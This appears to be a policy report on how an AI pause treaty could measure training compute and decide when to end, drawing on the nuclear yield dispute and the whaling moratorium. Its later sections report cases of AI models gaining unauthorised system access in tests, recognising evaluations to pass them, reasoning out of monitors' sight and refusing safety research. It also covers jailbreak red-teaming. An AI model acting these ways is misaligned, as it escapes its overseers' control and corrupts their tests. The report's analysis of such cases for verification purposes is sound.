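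When the two governments began observing the limit in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported several well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. In the example, applying half of the correction gives a reading of about 265 kilotons. This figure uses the published constants rather than the secret ones, but it illustrates how caution about missing a violation could produce false accusations.

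Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the charges that followed. From 1981 the executive branch repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations, even after it had raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated.

Officials also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviets had been testing up to 150 kilotons in those two years, the later tests must have exceeded that limit. But nobody had shown that they were testing up to the limit during that time, and the largest tests there had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Some seismologists suggested that the Soviet Union had simply moved its bigger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site.

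### The scientists who disagreed

In January 1987, Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the Soviet Union had complied with the 150-kiloton limit. Sykes and colleagues also recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons. Averaging in surface waves, which were available for two of the six, lowered the highest yield to 161 and put the mean just under 150. Surface waves provide a useful check because they largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, but the check isn't fully independent, since Sykes and colleagues chose their bias correction of 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves.

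Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, produced better evidence by studying the whole distribution of Soviet yields. Its head of treaty verification told the Senate in February 1987 that the Soviets appeared to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in May 1988. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. Administration witnesses told Congress that the study was "flawed". According to van der Vink, who had directed the study, and Paine, the witnesses never supplied the technical evidence that the committee asked for.

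### How often a lawful test would read too high

Even with the right bias correction, individual readings vary. American officials described their method as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of readings fall between half and twice the true yield. Readings for a 150-kiloton test would therefore usually fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

A test exactly at the limit would be measured as above it about half the time, because readings are as likely to be too high as too low. Better instruments would make the excess smaller but no less frequent. The last column of the table is calculated on the assumption that errors in the logarithm of yield follow a bell curve.

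| Method | Uncertainty factor | 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test | Chance it reads above 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, uncalibrated site | 2 | 75 to 300 | 25% |
| Several kinds of wave, uncalibrated site | 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 13% |
| Several kinds of wave, calibrated site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 4% |

Repeated testing makes a high reading very likely, even if every test complies with the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a country conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the other side measures them with a factor-of-two uncertainty, there is a 92% chance that at least one is measured at 225 kilotons or more.

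The Department of Defense told the Senate in 1987 that a test it estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and three such tests have about a 1 in 64,000 chance of all being estimated that low, so the uncertainty left less room to cheat than the statement suggested. These odds cover only random errors, which a cheat can't predict. A systematic error, such as a wrong bias correction, affects every test in the same direction, and a country that knew of one in its favour could exploit it. The main systematic error in this dispute made the Soviet tests look bigger than they were.

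In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, defended the finding of a likely violation. He told Congress that the United States called a violation likely because it could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. By that reasoning, a country can be found in likely violation just because the other side's instruments are too poor to confirm its compliance.

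### Two joint explosions and a new protocol

The original treaty's protocol addressed the bias by requiring each country to hand over geological data and the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area. But the exchange would happen only after ratification, and the Senate held back from ratifying partly because nobody could measure Soviet yields accurately enough, a concern the data would have eased. The governments did not exchange the data until June 1988. Many experts doubted the value of such data, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields it received.

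The Reagan administration wanted to use a different method, CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it does so indicates the yield. The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do equally well after calibration at the Soviet site. According to van der Vink and Paine, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons for yields near the limit.

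To settle the argument, the two governments agreed to try the methods on each other's explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* traces the idea to Geneva in 1987, where senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories were helping the diplomats resolve the deadlock. Each country hosted one test, in Nevada in August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in September. Scientists from both countries took measurements on site.

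The first result was awkward for Washington. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American bomb at around 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department said the test was "in conformity" with the limit. This was quite possibly true, since a bomb well under 150 kilotons could give those readings within CORRTEX's margin of error. But American officials were giving their own test an allowance for error they had denied to Soviet tests. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations far from Nevada had measured 140 kilotons.

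In a 1988 statement held by the Reagan Library, the White House still concluded that the experiments had shown its preferred method to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. In February 1990, the Bush administration softened the charge, reporting that "past evidence suggested" breaches. In June, the governments agreed on new protocols that allowed both on-site measurement of the larger tests and seismic monitoring. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

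Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the measurement uncertainty to delay a complete test ban, which both administrations opposed. They quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues", because time spent on it delayed stricter limits. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, so it would be of little use in verifying a complete ban. However, the Carter administration, which wanted a complete ban, had also protested about Soviet tests, so the bad correction could lead to accusations even when the officials involved did not oppose the treaty.

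### Writing the measurement into the agreement

The treaty's drafters could have prevented much of this dispute by including the conversion formula alongside the 150-kiloton limit. The parties would then have argued about the constants before signing, when neither knew which future tests would be judged over the limit. They could also have agreed on how to revise the constants when new evidence arrived. If a government keeps its formula secret, the other side can only deny the result.

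Joint calibration should come before the limit takes effect, or at least should not depend on a later vote. The parties also need to be able to check the calibration data themselves. In 1988 each side watched and measured the other's explosion, which was far more convincing than being sent a figure.

The treaty should also say how accurate the measurements need to be. In 1974 the American government considered a factor of two good enough. After it began promoting CORRTEX, it wanted a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people thought the standard had changed only because CORRTEX could meet the stricter one. If the text doesn't fix the standard, a government that has lost interest in the agreement can raise it until no method passes.

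The Office of Technology Assessment compared a reading of 160 kilotons under the 150-kiloton limit to driving at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, which police ignore because speedometers and radar are both imprecise. Police do stop a driver at 65, and by that analogy an inspector would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons before concluding that a violation had probably occurred.

A margin above the limit protects honest parties but lets some violations through. If the uncertainty factor is 1.3 and a party is accused only when a test measures above 190 kilotons, a party testing exactly at the limit would be falsely accused in about 4% of its tests, while a party testing at 190 would escape accusation half the time. Averaging a series of tests makes violations easier to detect. If a country conducted ten tests at 200 kilotons and the other side measured each to a factor of two, the average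 (on the logarithmic scale) would probably fall between about 160 and 250, which would indicate a violation even if no single measurement could. Averaging doesn't correct the error from a wrong bias correction, which is another reason to calibrate first.

### The same problem with FLOP

To enforce the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to measure training runs. A developer's own software can count operations precisely, but an inspector who doesn't trust it has to infer the total from the chips:

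operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Suppose inspectors establish that 1,000 H100s worked on one model for 30 days. If the chips used 16-bit numbers and reached 30% of their peak speed, they performed about 7.7 × 10^23 operations, and the run was legal. If they used 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed, and reached 50%, they performed about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The second figure is more than three times the first, about the same gap as between the Nevada and Semipalatinsk readings of a single bomb.

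The parties could narrow this gap as the nuclear powers did. Engineers from both countries could run a training job with a known number of operations on each type of chip and compare that number with the count from each side's monitoring. They would have to repeat this for new chips and after major software changes, as each geologically distinct part of a test site needs its own calibration.

Calibration can't settle how the treaty should count operations, though. A developer who performs 1.5 × 10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers has broken a 10^24 limit if every operation counts equally. If the treaty weights operations by their number of bits, with 16 bits as the standard, the same run counts as 7.5 × 10^23 and is legal. Either rule could work, but the parties have to choose one before the first run near the limit.

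Parties could also disagree about what counts as part of a training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^23 operations to train a model, and another 5 × 10^23 to have an older model write the training data. Counted together, they exceed the limit. Parties could have similar disputes over a run that crashes halfway and restarts, or over the failed attempts before a successful one. The kiloton limit didn't raise this problem, because everyone could agree on what counted as one bomb. Drafters could deal with the likely cases in an annex of worked examples, each with its official count.

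Once those definitions are settled, the treaty can allow a margin for measurement error. If joint tests showed that inspectors could measure a run to within a factor of 1.3, the treaty could treat a reading between 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24 as grounds for examining the developer's records, and a higher reading as evidence of a violation. Developers who wanted to avoid an examination could plan their runs for about 7.7 × 10^23, so that ordinary measurement error would rarely produce a reading above 10^24.

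## Conditions for ending an AI pause

Even if inspectors could count every operation in a training run, they would not know from the count whether a run ten times as large would be safe. The parties need a way to judge that before they raise the limit. The fullest published treatment of how they might do it is Finke's paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Finke sets four tests for an ending condition, grades seven kinds of condition against them and recommends a combination.

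### Four tests of a good condition

An accurate condition for ending a pause has to track the risk even while companies try to meet it early and others try to prolong the pause. The parties also need to agree on why they paused. If State A feared AI that escapes human control and State B feared mass unemployment, a breakthrough in controlling AI would address A's concern but not B's.

A condition for ending the pause may be hard to verify because its wording is ambiguous. Even if the wording is clear, one side may be unable to produce evidence that the other trusts. Finke warns that the methods for verifying the limit may not help much with checking these conditions. Inspectors who are good at finding chips have no special skill at telling whether safety research has worked.

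A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves governments free to act when they change their minds about AI. Governments with that freedom are less likely to cheat. Precedent also matters because governments may trust arrangements that have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke's ranking by weight (accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability, precedent) depends on how much governments fear AI and on the size of the American lead, which is about seven months. With a longer lead, the parties could choose a condition that was more accurate but harder to verify, provided the leading state cared most about the risk. A government that expects AI to greatly raise economic growth also has more reason to want accuracy, because it gains more from resuming as soon as that is safe.

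### Seven kinds of condition

The table gives Finke's grades, with the tests in order of weight.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Joint global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
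| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Condition to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

If the agreement sets no condition for ending the pause, the pause ends only if every party consents. Finke reasons that governments would consent once the risk had fallen, though they might also keep the pause longer than necessary. Finke grades the precedent for this option as medium in the paper's table but low in its text. Either grade is defensible, because none of the treaties in Finke's survey lists a finding that would end it, but all of them let a state leave on some terms. A pause with no withdrawal terms would therefore be unusual.

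At the end of a fixed time limit, the parties would hold a conference to vote on extending the pause. The time limit could serve as a stopgap while they develop a condition that tracks the risk.

An extraordinary-events clause, a formula from Cold War arms treaties, lets a state leave if events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The departing state decides whether this has happened, so the clause scores low on accuracy and verifiability. It also releases only that state and leaves the limit in place for the others, so it can supplement an ending condition but not replace one.

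The grades for an absence of AI incidents look too generous. The idea is that people will go on using existing AI during the pause, so a long stretch without serious harm suggests that the world is coping. Finke calls this weak evidence, and doubts that a safe record under the restrictions would show that AI would stay safe without them. That seems to deserve a low grade for accuracy, not a medium one. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. A database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, about one a day, with 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A condition that required a year with no incidents would probably never be met, so the parties would need to agree on which ones were serious enough to count.

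Governments would also need to agree on what caused each incident, and Finke notes that it may be unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside firm had misconfigured its test environment, which gave the models internet access, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One government could count all four as AI incidents while another counted none. If such incidents counted, a state that wanted the pause to end would have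 a reason to do less safety testing.

A joint global project would replace the competing national efforts. Its members could spend more on safety without losing a race, and the limit would still apply to everyone else. This condition has a high grade for verifiability because it is easy to see whether such a project exists. But the project would need its own rules for when to build more capable systems, so the parties would still have to write a safety condition. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the pause could end, that country could keep the pause in force by staying out.

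Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand its effects, such as cyberattacks and sudden job losses. This condition gets the only high grade for accuracy, because it is about the risk itself. But the grade applies to an ideal test of preparedness. Finke says it is still an open problem how to establish that there has been enough progress, and a poor test could be less accurate than a well-chosen date.

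Some parts of preparedness would be easy to verify, such as whether every state has submitted a plan for handling advanced AI. But governments are often late with such documents. Only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted their national plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. If a pause could not end until every state had submitted a plan, a state that wanted to prolong the pause could do so by withholding its plan.

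Finke does not add up the grades, but a rough sum shows how much the ranking of the conditions depends on them. The sum gives three points for high, two for medium and one for low, and multiplies the points by four, three, two and one, starting with the criterion Finke weights most heavily. Preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30, and the absence of incidents is second with 21. If the incident condition deserves only low for accuracy and medium for verifiability, it falls to 15 and comes last.

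Which condition scores highest also depends on how a government ranks the criteria. For a government that put verifiability first, then sovereignty, accuracy and precedent, a fixed time limit would score 23 and preparedness 21. Two governments could therefore accept all of Finke's other grades and still want different conditions. The more frightened one would ask for proof of progress, and the less frightened one for a fixed time limit.

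### What Finke recommends

Finke recommends combining a five-year term, which the parties may extend by two years, with conditions that a new organisation proposes and the parties approve. The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. A state may leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

The paper is vague about when the organisation starts work. According to the abstract, it exists from the beginning, but the conclusion only requires the parties to establish it at some point during the five years. If they took four years to agree on its staff and budget, the organisation would have one year left to solve what Finke calls an open problem.

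The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members who gave four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead. This reasoning assumes that a run at the limit needs a large new data centre. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100s could finish a run in a month, and the outsider could put them in an existing building. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and MIRI explains that the other parties may use this time to make sure the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

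Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because of a country outside the agreement, and would drop the clause if no such country existed. The expert organisation might also become unnecessary if researchers came to agree on what adequate preparation means. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts to find out how much they disagree, and expects that a survey now would produce many contradictory answers.

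### What other proposals would require

Scher and colleagues write that conditions for lifting the MIRI draft's restrictions "may include" four things:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
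- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and instability between states. Finke describes the global project as one of the "necessary conditions" in this proposal, which is stronger than "may include". The difference would matter in a treaty. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 70% chance of being met within ten years, independently of the others. The chance of the pause ending in that time would be 99% if any one condition were enough, but 24% if all four were necessary. In practice, meeting one condition would probably make the others somewhat more likely to be met, which would raise the 24%, but each added requirement would still make a long pause more likely.

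In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement that many prominent scientists and public figures signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met before the prohibition ends, but the statement does not guarantee that it will end once they are.

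Public support would be a new kind of condition for an arms-control treaty. It could be measured without understanding AI, but the parties would need to choose whose public counts, who runs the poll and what it asks. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. If the treaty required two-thirds support, the choice of poll could decide the outcome. Governments can also influence what their citizens think, and in China a foreign pollster could not easily check whether people had answered freely.

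PauseAI wants a stricter test than scientific consensus. It would allow training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed", and would require strong democratic control even over safe ones. It accepts that guaranteeing safety may never be possible, in which case the ban would be permanent. Many scientists could agree that a system was safe enough while refusing to guarantee its safety, so negotiators who treated the two tests as equivalent would be hiding a large disagreement.

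### What would count as passing

Finke sketches several more specific safety conditions without recommending any, and considers none sufficient alone. The parties would have to decide what counts as meeting each one.

The most demanding condition would require mathematical proof that an AI system is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that researchers extract the algorithms a neural network has learned, state the safety requirements in formal language and prove that the algorithms satisfy them. Many AI developers consider this infeasible. A trivially simple system could satisfy a treaty that required only a provably safe AI system, so Finke would require proofs for systems that can deliver a significant share of AI's economic benefits.

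A proof might also limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. If it shows that the chance of a harmful answer is at most one in a billion, a system that gives a billion answers a day could still give one harmful answer a day on average. That might be acceptable if the harmful answer is an insult, but not if it is working instructions for a biological weapon. A proof also covers only the written requirements, so the parties could accept the proof and still disagree about whether those requirements were enough.

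Timed attacks are more practical. Testers get a fixed number of hours and a reward for finding a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce something it should refuse to produce. Finke's example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that block harmful requests and answers. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, though testers got them for many individual questions. When the developer then opened the challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days.

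In the same test, the filters would have met a treaty condition of "no tester defeats all ten questions in 3,000 hours" but not one of "no harmful answers". By a standard statistical rule, even zero successes in 3,000 hours shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one success per 1,000 hours. Outside attackers who together spent 100,000 hours could therefore still succeed up to about 100 times. This estimate assumes that they are no more skilful than the testers, which the public challenge suggests is optimistic.

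A third approach would require developers to explain how their model produces its answers. Some researchers hope to list all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses internally. If the list were complete and accounted for the model's behaviour, inspectors could look for dangerous features directly. Finke notes that there is no agreed way to turn this into a precise test. An explanation that accounts for 99% of a model's behaviour might still miss dangerous behaviour in the remaining 1%.

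The leading research teams have also moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Neither team has shown that a full explanation is impossible, and a long pause would give them more time to look for one. But a treaty that required a full explanation would depend on a research programme that its best-known practitioners have largely put aside.

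Inspectors might settle for reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this method is getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Inspectors could also look for bad behaviour directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to engage with safety research. A model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it, so a treaty would have to specify whether a refusal counts as a pass, a failure or no result. OpenAI warns in its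 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and this would apply to any test of this kind.

That leaves expert judgement, which Finke would collect through a council appointed by the parties. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke's text would then end the agreement if the risk is "substantially lower with the agreement in place", which must be a slip, since that would be a reason to keep it. The sensible rule would end the agreement when keeping it no longer reduces the risk much. A government might reject the estimate if it is willing to take more risk than the council is, so Finke also considers giving the council a list of technical problems and asking only whether researchers have solved them.

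The council's answer could depend on how its question is worded. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. This researcher might vote to end the pause if asked whether existing models were safe, but would presumably vote to continue it if asked whether much more capable models would be safe.

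### How well experts and AI can judge safety research

Any test that relies on expert judgment assumes that experts can tell good safety work from bad. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to this in *TASTE* by having an AI model write safety research proposals and asking experienced researchers to score them from one to five. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

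Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. This figure compares researchers with people from the other pair, so partners persuading each other can't explain the rise. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

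Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that human researchers would agree with the expert labels on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, or about 55 pairs. Someone guessing would get between 37 and 55 right in 95% of attempts, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own.

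Judging a proposal differs from judging whether a system is safe. A treaty council would see finished research and have months to study it, while a reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But the experts' task in the study was also easier in one way, because the 77% applies only to pairs in which one proposal seemed clearly better. The decision to end a pause is likely to be close, so agreement could be nearer to the 53%. The improvement after discussion suggests that council members should debate the decision before they vote, and the models' scores suggest that governments should not yet rely on AI to break a tie.

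AI does much better when success can be measured with a number. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small models, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about half an hour on a single chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held up in separate audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

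If a treaty's ending condition were a set of scores on public safety tests, AI agents might satisfy it within months, but that would not settle whether the parties should end the pause. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that some safety questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. An ending condition has to answer that question, because researchers can test only the models that the pause allows, while the parties have to decide about models that nobody has built.

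Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can close this gap by doing the research itself. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the hardest alignment problems, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use until those problems are solved. Scher and colleagues also see little reason to be confident that such systems would be aligned, or that people could get useful work from misaligned ones.

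Finke's gradual increases would help somewhat. Before each increase, researchers could publish predictions of how a larger model would behave on a set of safety tests. If the parties tripled the limit and the predictions proved right, they would have better grounds for tripling it again. If the predictions proved wrong, the parties could restore the old limit, although the larger model would already exist. However, the parties would get no warning if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between one step and the next.

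### Meeting the target without serving its purpose

Developers can often improve a test score without improving what the test is supposed to measure. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in different ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score, but the model did no better in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

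A treaty council that saw only the test scores could not tell whether a model had learned to behave well or only to pass the tests. The experiment also gives some reason for optimism, since training on quite different material did change how the models behaved. But Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training carries over to new situations and much of it doesn't, so the council should test models in situations that the developer did not know about in advance.

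A model can also defeat a test by recognising it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about changes at Google DeepMind, the speaker recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but had detected that it was being tested. A model could meet a simple pass mark this way without its developer cheating. A treaty could require evidence that the model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is testing it, but researchers would have to examine its internal computation to find out what it believes.

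A target may also measure something that is only related to its purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. This is useful work and shows that Anthropic has become good at finding jailbreaks, but it does not show that few remain. Anthropic also chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success, and a rival government would want a part in all three steps.

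### Blocking and staging the evidence

State A, which wants to resume, would benefit from evidence that looks better than it is. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the web page on which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. In the early afternoon, the page listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and the previous model's figure had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. That may well be true, but if a treaty had set the pass mark at 3%, the model would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second. The other party could not tell an honest correction from a self-serving one unless it could rerun the test.

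A developer can also choose which reviews the world sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR, the evaluator the reviewers work for, expects different terms in future. But a less scrupulous developer could use the same right to hide bad results. If an unsafe system has a 30% chance of getting a favourable report from any one reviewer, a developer that commissions five independent reviews has an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable report, and it could publish only the best. The agreement could prevent this by requiring developers to register each review before it begins, so that everyone could see which ones were never published.

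State B, which wants the pause to continue, can block the evidence needed to end it. It can refuse inspectors access to its models, instruct its scientists not to take part in joint tests, or veto experiments that need an exemption from the limit. If the condition requires a consensus of experts, B only needs to appoint a few who will never agree. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because there are usually respectable reasons to want more data.

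Withheld evidence needs to be treated differently at the end of a pause than at the start. If missing results counted as a sign of danger at the end too, one party could prolong the pause by withholding its own. The parties could instead agree that missing evidence counts against whoever withheld it. For example, if one party refused to let its laboratories take part in a joint test, the council deciding whether to end the pause would use only the other party's results.

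Joint tests would make both tactics harder. Each side could write half of the questions and keep them secret until the day of the test. Inspectors from both sides could choose which copy of the model to test and record the result before either government saw it. Each set of questions could be used only once, because developers could train on them afterwards. Raising the limit in ten steps would therefore require ten sets, each hard enough for a model that did not exist when the parties signed the agreement.

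## Past moratoria that waited for a condition

None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies a finding that would end it. But a moratorium can also be a new rule under an existing treaty, a halt in funding or a promise among scientists. At least four moratoria of these kinds were meant to last only until someone finished a piece of scientific or technical work. One ended after seven months and another after three years. A third became a permanent ban, and the fourth, on commercial whaling, is still in force after 40 years.

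### Zero catches, with a review by 1990

The 1946 whaling convention aims to conserve whales and to let the whaling industry develop in an orderly way. Its members meet as the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits in a binding annex called the Schedule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) explains that changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, whereas a simple majority can pass a non-binding resolution. A member is exempt from a change to the Schedule if it formally objects before the deadline.

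Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium, and over the next decade governments made 29 proposals for one. The International Whaling Commission's scientists at first saw no scientific justification for a blanket moratorium and preferred separate limits for each stock (the whales of one species in one area). But they often lacked the data to set those limits.

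In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than it needed. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes the new rule, paragraph 10(e), which set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". "By 1990 at the latest", the Commission would make a "comprehensive assessment" of the decision's effect on whale numbers and "consider modification of this provision", including new catch limits.

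The whaling moratorium set a date for a review but named no result that would oblige the members to allow whaling again. The word "thereafter" meant that the catch limit would stay at zero unless a new limit won three-quarters of the votes. If the drafters had written "for five seasons" instead, a little over a quarter of the members could have let the moratorium lapse by blocking its renewal under the same voting rule.

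Countries voted for the whaling moratorium for different reasons. The IWC cites both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" in a background note to its *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002). Spain called the measure a temporary interruption. Britain said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", but it also wanted better methods of killing whales before hunting resumed, a condition that did not depend on how many whales there were.

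### The catch formula

The scientists missed the 1990 deadline. They could not assess the effects of the moratorium because they lacked suitable data, so they assessed the whale stocks instead and spent eight years developing a new formula for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure.

The formula allows no hunting of a stock that has fallen below 54% of its size before whaling began, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. Above that level, it sets quotas low enough for the stock to grow past 70%. It also accounts for errors in population counts and old catch records. Morishita cites a fisheries scientist on the IWC's committee who said that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if they had to meet the same standard. Some stocks of minke whales, a small and abundant species, would still meet it.

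In 1992 the scientific committee unanimously recommended a draft, and the Commission accepted it. A year later the committee delivered the finished version, but the Commission did not adopt it. The committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, asking what the point of having scientists was if their unanimous advice was "treated with such contempt".

The Commission accepted the formula in 1994. But its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until the members had also agreed on an inspection and observation scheme, rules for surveys and a way to keep total catches within the limits. All of this had to go into the Schedule, which required another three-quarters vote. That year the members also created a Southern Ocean sanctuary where commercial whaling is illegal regardless of how many whales live there.

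### Twelve years on inspection

The members had good reason to want inspectors. A safe quota does little to protect whales if crews can exceed it unnoticed, and the members had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches for years, including large numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

The talks on inspection began in 1994. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, a history of those talks, lists what was unresolved in 2001: how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, how fast crews must report a kill, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, how to check what markets sold, and who would pay. By 2004 the members were also arguing about animal welfare, whaling for research and sanctuaries.

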